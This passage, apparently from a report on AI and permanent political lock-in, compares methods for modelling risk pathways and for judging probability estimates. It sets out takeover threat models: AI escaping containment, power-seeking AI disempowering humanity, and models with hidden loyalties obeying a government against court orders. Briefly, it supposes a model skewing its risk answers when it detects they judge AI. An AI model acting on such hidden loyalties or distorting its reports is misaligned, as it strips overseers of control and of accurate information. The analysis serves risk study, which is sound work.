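### From feasible to likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution they could not later change, but they offer one general reason to expect lock-in anyway. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% within a thousand years and over 99.99% within ten thousand. The calculation fails if the yearly chance falls towards zero, but that would suggest the society had already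 made itself stable in at least one respect.

Many people would have motives to make a political order permanent. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would also have a selfish reason to make the regime last. And if AI made wars and revolutions happen much faster, people might demand far more stable institutions even to live safely through an ordinary lifetime.

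Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider getting powerful actors to agree a bigger obstacle than the cost. AI might help with that too. Two rival states could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, and give those systems enough force to uphold it. MacAskill adds that each side would have to verify that the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. Governments might accept such an arrangement to prevent a war, without deciding whether later generations could amend it.

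## How the pathways are drawn as diagrams and models

Every route to lock-in has many steps, and the dependencies between them are hard to follow in prose. Researchers therefore often draw a route as a diagram, with boxes for events or conditions and lines for the connections between them. Some also assign probabilities and calculate an overall one. Each type of diagram leaves out some kinds of connection, so the choice of diagram affects the result.

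| Form | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Which combinations of events would produce a bad outcome | Loops, and influences that only make an event more likely |
| Influence diagram | How decisions and chance events affect later events | Loops |
| Bayesian network | How the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it | Loops, unless the analyst draws each variable again for every period |
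| Feedback-loop diagram | How a change can come back round to strengthen or weaken itself | Probabilities, and the size of each effect |
| Simulation | How quantities, or the behaviour of many actors, change over time | Anything the modeller has not written a rule for |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of diagram or model suits which AI risk. It concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. Political lock-in has had much less attention. Analysts of cyberattacks can start from a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take, but there is no such catalogue for loss of control.

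### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, the "top event", and works back through the events that could produce it. The branches join at AND gates, where every event has to happen, or at OR gates, where any one is enough. For the president who never gives up emergency powers, the top event might require obedient machines AND courts that can't stop them. The courts might fail because the judges are afraid OR because nobody carries out their rulings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use fault trees on a large scale to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

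Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. Their tree joins six conditions with AND gates, so the catastrophe needs all six, and preventing any one would be enough to avert it. The conditions are that such self-improvement is possible, somebody builds an AI that can begin it, containment fails, humans fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters the AI.

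Barrett and Baum also added decisions, such as setting up boards to review risky research, with arrows to the events each decision might affect. These parts of the model are influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with boxes for choices. The decision to encourage safety research alone has 30 separate influences, because it could help more with some kinds of failure than with others.

The diagrams give no probabilities, and some gates are marked "AND/OR?" because it was unclear which type to draw. Uncertainty about the gate can matter more than uncertainty about the probabilities. Suppose a country has two safeguards against a coup, and each has an independent 30% chance of failing. If the plotters have to get past both (an AND gate), their chance of success is 9%. If getting past either one is enough (an OR gate), it is 51%. Analysts often can't tell which case applies. For example,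 a leader who controls the supreme court may or may not also need to control the electoral commission.

The tree also doesn't model lock-in. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself catastrophic. An AI that ruled forever and treated people well would therefore never trigger their top event. Anyone studying lock-in would have to replace the top event and decide whether permanence alone is enough to trigger the new one.

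Fault trees work best when analysts can list the ways a system might fail. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine the failure rates of the parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that modern AI systems don't divide up this way and can fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. It recommends tracing paths both forwards from a system's capabilities and backwards from possible harms, and estimating probabilities in wide bands, such as factors of ten.

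Politicians are at least as inventive as AI systems at getting around obstacles. A leader who can't get control of the army may turn to the courts or the broadcasters, so blocking one branch of a political fault tree can make another more likely. If the tree's probabilities are fixed, it will show less risk from the blocked branch but no added risk from the others.

### Arrows that stand for evidence

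In some well-known maps of AI risk, the arrows do not represent causes. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram of the questions that divided researchers, in which the arrows represent flows of evidence or loose relations. One question is whether small problems could build up to a catastrophe as AI gained influence. As a commenter pointed out, the diagram covers AI accidents but not misuse, so it does not include coups.

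The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) built on this map and put it into software that can hold probability estimates. An arrow in the MTAIR map means that learning about one thing should change the estimate of another, sometimes but not always because the first causes the second. A later product of the project, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, also represents how far experts disagree.

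The difference between evidence and causes matters to anyone who wants to prevent lock-in. If rich families start moving their money abroad, that may be good evidence that a coup is coming, so a map of evidence should have an arrow from the transfers to the coup. But a government that blocked the transfers would lose the warning without preventing the coup.

*Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) examines how AI changes power relationships and access to information. A risk factor here is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The longer paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), proposes that effects of AI that researchers have already documented could be risk factors, even without AGI. This fits the evidence on facial recognition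 and Chinese police, which also concerns fairly simple AI. But the proposal is a hypothesis, and identifying a risk factor does not show how much it adds to the risk.

### Two routes with a cause in common

In a Bayesian network, each variable's probability depends only on the variables with arrows into it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such networks partly because they make these dependencies clear. The networks are particularly useful when several routes to a bad outcome share a cause.

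Suppose there are two routes to a seizure of power, one through the head of an AI company and one through a head of government, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Now suppose that both routes depend on whether one AI developer gets a long lead over its rivals. The chance of a long lead is 20%. Each route has a 42% chance of succeeding if there is a long lead and a 2% chance if there isn't. Each still has a 10% chance overall, since 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10. The chance that at least one succeeds is now

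0.2 × (1 − 0.58²) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 16.4%

| | Independent routes | Routes that share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one route succeeds | 19% | 16.4% |
| Both routes succeed | 1% | 3.6% |
| At least one succeeds, after a reform that completely blocks the other | 10% | 10% |
| At least one succeeds, after a policy that prevents the long lead | Cannot calculate | 4% |

The total risk is slightly lower when the two routes share a common cause, because they then tend to succeed in the same circumstances. But preventing that cause, the long lead, cuts the risk from 16.4% to about 4%, while completely blocking one route leaves it at 10%. A fault tree with two separate branches doesn't show this because it has no box for the lead. An analyst could add the lead to both branches, but only after noticing that it mattered.

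The network also shows how a warning should change the probabilities. If one route turned out to be succeeding, the probability of a long lead would rise from 20% to 84%, and the probability of the other route from 10% to about 36%. If the routes were independent, the other route's probability would stay at 10%. A government that uncovered a plot inside an AI company would therefore have good reason to investigate its own ministers as well.

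Reliance on the same few suppliers is another possible common cause. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provided 88% of the language-model services that businesses used through programming interfaces. A fault in one company's models could affect many firms at once. If ministries, courts and newspapers all used the same models, a hidden loyalty in those models could weaken several checks on power that appear independent.

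Quantifying these models properly takes many numbers. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes needs 4 probabilities, one for each combination of the causes' values, and a variable with seven causes needs 128. Jackson and colleagues count 10 correlations between pairs of parameters in a model with five parameters, and 45 in a model with ten. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, so these correlations don't have to be estimated, but Jackson and colleagues consider that assumption rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it.

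### Influence that runs in both directions

Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point. This makes them awkward for modeling politics, where influence often runs in both directions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how voters in a democracy restrict what the government can do by threatening to remove it, and how the government can restrict voters in turn, for instance by limiting free speech. AI may strengthen the government's side of this relationship more than the voters'.

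An analyst can work within the ban on loops by drawing each variable once per year, so that press freedom in 2030 affects the election of 2031, which affects press freedom in 2032. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible but warn that it greatly increases the number of parameters to estimate.

A feedback-loop diagram shows loops directly by marking whether each change increases or decreases the next one. In a reinforcing loop, a government that controls more of the news faces less criticism, wins elections more easily and takes over more of the news. In a balancing loop, its control provokes protests that force it to loosen that control. Most countries have both loops, and the diagram alone can't show which is stronger.

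A diagram of a reinforcing loop is very weak evidence of lock-in until somebody measures how large each gain is relative to the last. Suppose a government gains 10 percentage points of control over the news, and each gain leads to another one half as large the following year. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they add up to 20 points. If each gain is instead 90% as large as the last, they add up to 100 points and the government ends up controlling all the news, but the diagram looks the same.

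Modellers can also leave out a feedback loop. Petr Jedlička accuses proponents of gradual disempowerment of omitting feedback that would slow the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* traces this omission to the assumption, shared by several such accounts, that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. A diagram based on that assumption would have arrows leading out of AI progress but none leading in. Voters, strikers and legislators could do nothing to slow it, so the conclusion that they lose power would be partly built into the diagram.

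### Flowcharts and multiplied risks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) contains six flowcharts that lead from a hazard to a harm. The one for gradual loss of control begins with AI that can do many kinds of work. As its use spreads, it displaces workers, who end up unable to afford what they need to survive. Chin classes this risk as arising from complicated interactions among many parties, but the flowchart runs in one direction.

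The flowchart also leaves out politics. People who have lost their jobs can still vote to tax the owners of AI, and the flowchart doesn't show why they would fail. Chin gives authoritarian rule even less space. Chin draws no flowchart for AI surveillance and mentions it only briefly, as a risk similar to bioweapons because both involve deliberate misuse.

Chin compares sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected president only months after his coalition had gained votes. The coup shows how quickly an established government can fall. But the dictatorship that followed ended after 17 years, so the comparison applies to seizing power, not to keeping it permanently. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart covers only one scenario and that none includes probabilities.

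Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, went a step further. Their August study is about war, but its method would suit lock-in too. They asked whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers could lead to catastrophe as AI improves. They first drew a causal model of each route, then turned it into a multiplication where the evidence allowed, and finally judged how AI might change each term. For a small war that grows into a war between great powers, they multiply

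rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

They label the result as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one. That can't be quite right, because a probability that already assumes a smaller war should not depend on how often such wars happen. The product makes more sense as the expected number of great-power wars in a year. There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024. If great powers backed opposing sides in 10% of them, 1% of those escalated, and leaders calmed half of the escalations, the result would be about 0.03, or one great-power war every 33 years. (Only the 61 is a real figure.)

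Kempkey and colleagues filled in their formulas with probability words instead of numbers, using the scale of British intelligence analysts, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. The words describe how confident they are that a term will rise, not how far it will rise. If AI is "highly likely" to increase the success rate of terrorist attacks, the rate might go from 10% to 11% or from 10% to 60%. They warn readers about this limitation, because of which the formula can help identify the terms to examine but can't give a total.

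Kempkey and colleagues identified five variables that appear on several of their routes: the quality of information, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened the great powers feel, the spread of AI capabilities, and the erosion of norms. These are good targets for policy for the same reason as the long lead in the invented example. But they treat each route separately, so their total will be too low if the routes strengthen one another and too high if several routes count the same cause.

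They decided not to write a formula for loss of control over AI, because the mechanisms were too speculative and numbers would have given false precision. The last links of a path to permanent rule are at least as speculative, so a modeller of lock-in might reasonably do the same.

### Seven factors and an arrow to lock-in

One published diagram does have a box for political lock-in. The AI Transition Model, on a website called the Longterm Wiki, starts from seven root factors and connects them to political lock-in by strong, medium and weak arrows. It gives these scores:

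| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Ownership of AI | 85 |
| AI capabilities | 70 |
| Misalignment | 60 |
| Turbulence during the transition | 40 |
| Misuse | 35 |

Language models wrote at least part of the site's text. The site's creator calls it experimental and warns that uncited percentages and grades may be a model's guesses. The scores are therefore not evidence of how likely lock-in is or what causes it. The diagram's method is still worth examining, because people also make diagrams like this.

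It is hard to tell what the scores measure. An 85 for ownership could mean that a few companies already own most AI, that concentrated ownership would greatly increase the chance of lock-in, or that policymakers should focus most on ownership. These claims are very different, because a factor can be at a high level today and have little effect, or have a large effect and be almost impossible to change.

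The scores can't be shares of the total risk, since they add up to 290. If they were independent probabilities, the chance of lock-in would depend on the missing gates. It would be 5% if lock-in needed all five factors and 99% if any one were enough. Labelling the arrows strong, medium or weak doesn't help decide which figure is right, because the labels don't show how the factors combine.

The factors probably interact. Concentrated ownership of AI that can only draft emails is no threat to a parliament, and highly capable AI is less of a threat if hundreds of rival organisations each have some. The danger comes mostly from concentrated ownership and high capability together, which separate scores for each can't represent. A Bayesian network could represent this, but it would need 32 probabilities for these five factors, even if each were only present or absent.

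As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, misalignment makes rule by AI more likely and rule by a human dictator less likely. A single arrow from misalignment to lock-in would therefore combine these opposite effects, and a weak arrow might mean that both are small or that both are large and nearly cancel. Drawing AI takeover and human dictatorship as separate boxes would avoid this ambiguity.

Some of the factors also overlap. Rapid gains in capability would cause much of the turbulence, and a company that owned most of the world's AI would have the best opportunity to misuse it. Adding up the scores would therefore count some of the same danger twice. And if these are root factors, nothing in the diagram causes them. The diagram then can't show that a government used its power to bring AI companies under its ownership, even though such a government could be well on its way to lock-in.

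### What a simulation can add

A simulation follows rules step by step, so it can include loops and delays. One type, the agent-based model, gives each person or organisation its own rule, which can reveal effects that averages hide.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a classic case of a crowd on the edge of a riot. It works equally well for a mutiny in which 100 soldiers are ordered to fire on protesters. One soldier will refuse whatever the others do, another will refuse once one soldier has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99 refusals. All 100 end up refusing. If a robot that always obeys replaces the second soldier, the first still refuses, but the next human needs to see two refusals and sees only one, so no one else refuses.

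The army is 99% human, and its average willingness to refuse has hardly changed, so a diagram with an arrow from "share of soldiers replaced" to "chance of mutiny" would probably suggest a small effect. The example shows that it isn't safe to assume a human gate weakens in proportion to the number of people at it, although real soldiers don't have such neatly spaced thresholds, and one robot would matter much less in a less fragile chain.

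### A simulation that ends in autocracy

In 2026, an individual writer presented a simulation of a contest between AI companies and the public, and estimated a 55% to 65% chance of stable autocracy within 20 years. A forum automatically rejected the write-up under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so the simulation is best judged by its assumptions, which the writer sets out unusually fully.

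In the simulation, the companies' share of power grows with their technical lead, the value of the work that AI takes over, and their share of the market. The public becomes aware of the problem about a year and a half after unemployment becomes visible, and policy follows two and a half years after that. Meanwhile the companies spend more on lobbying, which weakens any laws that pass. The remaining resistance is

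strength of policy × (1 − share that lobbying cancels)

The model reaches a crisis when the companies hold 60% of power. This happens between 2031 and 2041, depending on how quickly AI displaces workers. Resistance is below 8% in every version, and the time to act runs out around 2027.

The result depends heavily on lobbying. If policy is at 40% of full strength and lobbying cancels 80% of it, resistance is 8%. If lobbying cancels half, resistance is 20%. The modeller concedes that the lobbying estimate is the part of the simulation with the least evidence. It is based on how fast lobbying budgets have grown, but spending money on politicians does not guarantee control over them, as the AI industry's campaign groups found in the 2026 midterms.

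Those elections also cast doubt on the way the simulation ties public awareness to unemployment, because AI became a campaign issue without mass job losses. The modeller discusses whether heavy lobbying would provoke opposition and accepts that this could matter, but does not give it its own feedback loop. The simulation also treats the AI companies as fairly united, leaves out energy limits, and assumes smooth growth.

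Its political variable is also vague. The modeller defines stable autocracy as ten or fewer organisations controlling more than 60% of the world's economic power, in a way that sustains itself and that ordinary democratic means can't reverse. Ten companies could pass the 60% mark while elections still worked, and a dictator could rule a country whose companies owned very little. A share of economic power therefore doesn't show whether democracy could reverse the situation, which is the central issue.

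The 55% to 65% estimate is the modeller's own judgement, not a result of the simulation, which produces dates. The modeller also gives 15% to competing autocracies, 10% to a sudden public awakening, 10% to physical limits on AI and 15% to successful early reform. With the main estimate, these add up to between 105% and 115%. They could be consistent if some of the outcomes overlap, but the modeller doesn't explain how. The simulation is more useful for comparing delays, for example to estimate how much sooner a legislature would have to act if companies' power grew twice as fast.

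### Filling in a single arrow

Many of these faults are easier to see when someone tries to spell out every step that one arrow represents. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that an account of concentrated power must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly defines a risk scenario as a logical sequence of causal steps from a hazard to a harm, including events that might intervene.

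Take the arrow from concentrated ownership of AI to political lock-in. One way to fill it in would be:

1. One company supplies the AI that runs most ministries and police forces.
2. The head of government and the company agree that the systems will put the government's orders first.
3. The government loses an election and refuses to leave.
4. A court orders the police systems to stop obeying it, and they don't.
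5. The government is still in office ten years later, after replacing the systems at least once.

Each step now has somebody who could prevent it. A procurement office could buy from several suppliers, engineers could leak the agreement, and human police could refuse to work alongside the machines. The later steps are events people could observe, which improves on a box labelled "political lock-in", although ten years in office is far from permanent. The chain also needs arrows that lead back. The company's dominance might alarm the legislature into breaking it up before the second step, or the agreement might make the company richer and even harder to replace.

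This replaces one arrow with five boxes, several loops and perhaps a dozen unknown probabilities. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that so much detail is worthwhile when data are scarce, because it can look more accurate than it is. Jackson and colleagues favour comparing the results of several simpler models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of the total risk might differ by a factor of ten, while both models imply that buying from several suppliers would reduce the risk more than retraining judges. A legislature could act on that without knowing which estimate was right.

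## How much confidence the estimates deserve

The probability of a long chain of events is very sensitive to small changes in the probability of each step. Suppose a path to lock-in has six steps, and a forecaster gives each step the same probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. At 70% per step, the whole path has a 12% chance; at 80%, it has 26%; and at 90%, it has 53%. Few people could explain why they think a political event is 80% likely rather than 70% or 90%, but here that choice can change the outcome from fairly unlikely to more likely than not.

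If the forecaster's estimates are too high for some steps and too low for others, the errors partly cancel. Suppose the correct probability for each of the six steps is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70% and 90%, independently of the others. The combined probability would then be between about 19% and 35% nine times in ten. The extremes of 12% and 53% become realistic when a single habit, such as a general distrust of dramatic claims, biases every estimate in the same direction.

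### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, used a chain like this to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
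| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Versions that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

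The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. Small increases in each of six probabilities can double their product. Six probabilities of 61% multiply to about 5%, and six of 68% to about 10%.

Carlsmith called the 5% estimate "highly-unstable" from the start, and would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that didn't fit the premises. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader objected that 5% means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the reader thought was far too high. A low probability is also a strong claim, but the objection doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

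For lock-in, the fifth premise matters most. Its 40% estimate covers AI systems gaining control, people failing to correct this, and the result lasting, which are three of the four links in any pathway to lock-in. Someone who doubts that AI could seize power and someone who expects AI to seize power and then lose it could therefore give the same lower figure, despite expecting very different futures.

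### Whether long chains push estimates down

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a very small one.

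Yudkowsky's main complaint, quoted in the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people estimating the probability of each step in a chain forget to update on the earlier steps having happened. A candidate who has won the early primaries is stronger than he looked the summer before. Similarly, a president whose police robots have already ignored one court order has a better chance of getting away with ignoring the next.

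People are also reluctant to write down high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the betting markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Anyone who has read that people are usually overconfident would hesitate to give such high figures without a market to back them up. But a forecaster who splits a scenario into ten steps and never gives any step more than 80% can't give the whole scenario more than 11%, however likely it is.

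A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith's report for asking how the world might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Eli suspects that this lowers people's estimates, and notes that Nate Soares raised a similar objection.

An estimate can depend heavily on whether the forecaster lists the steps towards catastrophe or the steps needed to avoid it. Suppose that avoiding permanent autocracy requires six things to go right, such as developers making AI safe, armies dividing control of their machines and legislatures staying able to overrule presidents. If each has an 80% chance, given the others before it, all six go right only 26% of the time, so the chance of permanent autocracy is at least 74%. Six steps towards catastrophe at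 80% each would instead give a 26% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities in a chain tends to make the final outcome look unlikely, whichever outcome it is. A forecaster can check for this by building both chains, since the two answers should add up to 100% if they cover every possibility.

Multiplying the probabilities still gives exactly the right answer for a given route if each one takes account of the earlier steps. Silver's failure also proves little by itself, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The multiple-stage fallacy is a claim about how people choose their numbers, and it doesn't establish how far to raise a particular estimate.

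### Whether stories and extra routes push them up

Detailed stories can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although a break in relations after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

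Accounts of lock-in can easily lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a general claim that includes it. The coup scenario with Nathan Reeves, his secretly loyal AI systems and the robots around the White House is easier to believe than a general statement that someone might seize power. Each added detail makes the story more convincing, even though it lowers the probability that events will happen exactly that way.

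*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that adding up the different ways an outcome could happen can inflate an estimate too. Suppose ten independent routes could lead to permanent autocracy, each with a true chance of 1%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If a forecaster feels 1% is too dismissive and writes 3% for each, the total rises to 26%.

Carlsmith mostly multiplied the probabilities of successive steps, while the 23% estimate for rule by fewer than 25 people combines several routes to that outcome. The two estimates concern different outcomes and rest on different assumptions, but some of the gap between them might come from the difference in method.

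### What AI researchers and risk experts estimated

A survey avoids relying on one forecaster's judgment, but its answers can vary widely. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and one question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

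That range reflects how much the researchers disagree. It is too wide for either the median or the mean to represent the field's opinion, and a government could triple its estimate just by switching from one to the other. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that the share of respondents who put the risk above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded. The researchers' timelines also changed between a survey a year earlier and this one, with the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moving 13 years closer.

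The question fits some pathways to lock-in better than others. AI takeover clearly counts as disempowerment of the human species. A world ruled by 20 people with obedient AI might not, since the rulers would be human. A respondent who feared that outcome most could therefore reasonably have answered 0%.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts directly about concentrated power in a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, and participants rated only those they said they knew about. Eighty participants claimed expertise in "power centralization".

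For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once for a world that carries on as usual and once for a world where governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for four of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical measures |
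|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% | 7% |

The 18% estimate in the third row covers much more than the chance of dictatorship. The definition of power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of wealth, and harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or led to "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A participant who expected AI monopolies to do more than $100 billion of damage and never thought about dictators could have given the same answer as one who expected a world government. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

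The scale separates seizing power from keeping it, with an "authoritarian takeover" at the second-highest level and only lock-in at the top. But participants considered outcomes only up to 2030, when any autocracy that AI had created would be at most five years old, so they could only have been judging whether it looked permanent.

The panel's average estimate of 18% has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true risk is 95% likely to lie in that range, since similar experts could all be wrong in the same way.

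Saeri and colleagues give reasons to suspect that the panel's estimates were too high. Some participants had put themselves forward, participants rated the risks they worked on, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Estimates from such tournaments for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but these were for catastrophes that kill at least 800 million people.

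The panel's figures also can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance that at least one caused a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked participants for a joint estimate.

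### Why 241 models are not 241 opinions

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question about extinction and disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. Estimates rose with the model's price, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2% for one at the highest. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher.

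Asking another model does little to check an estimate, even when the models agree, because they learned from much of the same writing, probably including published polls on this question, and their developers trained them in similar ways to give acceptable answers. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much the shared sources matter. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

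n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 among leading models. At that level, all 241 would be worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, and adding a thousand more would make almost no difference. People share sources too, but the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so the 1,321 researchers would be worth between three and ten independent forecasters.

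Language models can be good forecasters in other settings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes systems that break a question into smaller ones, search for current information and combine the forecasts of several models. ForecastBench compares the forecasts of people and AI systems on questions whose answers become known, so developers can see which methods work. Kauk's models answered without searching the web, and nobody can check their estimates against a known answer.

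The models' 10% estimate also has little to do with human power grabs. Kauk asked each model to choose the most likely cause from four options. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers and competitive pressure for 10%. Almost none named malicious use, which included AI-powered propaganda and surveillance. The wording posed the same difficulty for models as for human respondents when the concern was dictatorship.

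Some researchers already use language models in place of human experts to estimate AI risks. Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop did not cover political outcomes, warn that this is circular because the forecasting tool is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. A more capable model might even distort its answers if it detected that people were using them to judge AI. Estimates could also converge without anyone learning anything about the risk if experts consult models before filling in surveys and developers train new models on the results.

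### A poor record on AI and a better one on the economy

Forecasts about AI capabilities have been easier to check, and many were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most forecasters and still fell well short:

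| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

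Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on several other tests, but were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The large errors in Todd's review may be due in large part to the longer forecast period, and Todd also blames uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last.

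The technical estimates were too low, but that doesn't justify raising every political estimate. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Political outcomes depend on what institutions do with a technology, so they may track the economy more closely than they track test scores. Political forecasts also have a poor record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' predictions over about two decades and found that they often did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue.

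If highly capable strategic AI were certain, the first premise in Carlsmith's chain would rise from 65% to 100%, and the overall probability would rise from about 5% to about 8%. Making the second premise certain as well would bring it to about 10%. The other four premises concern how AI systems would behave and whether people could stop them, and a surprising result on a mathematics test doesn't settle those questions.

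Faster progress could still change the later premises indirectly. Legislatures and courts would have less time to learn from early failures, and a short lead over rivals would be a bigger advantage. A researcher who expected AI to solve a famous open problem in 2054 might also have thought safeguards could wait until the 2040s. The forecasting record therefore supports preparing sooner more than it supports any particular probability of lock-in.

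### Forecasting what has never happened

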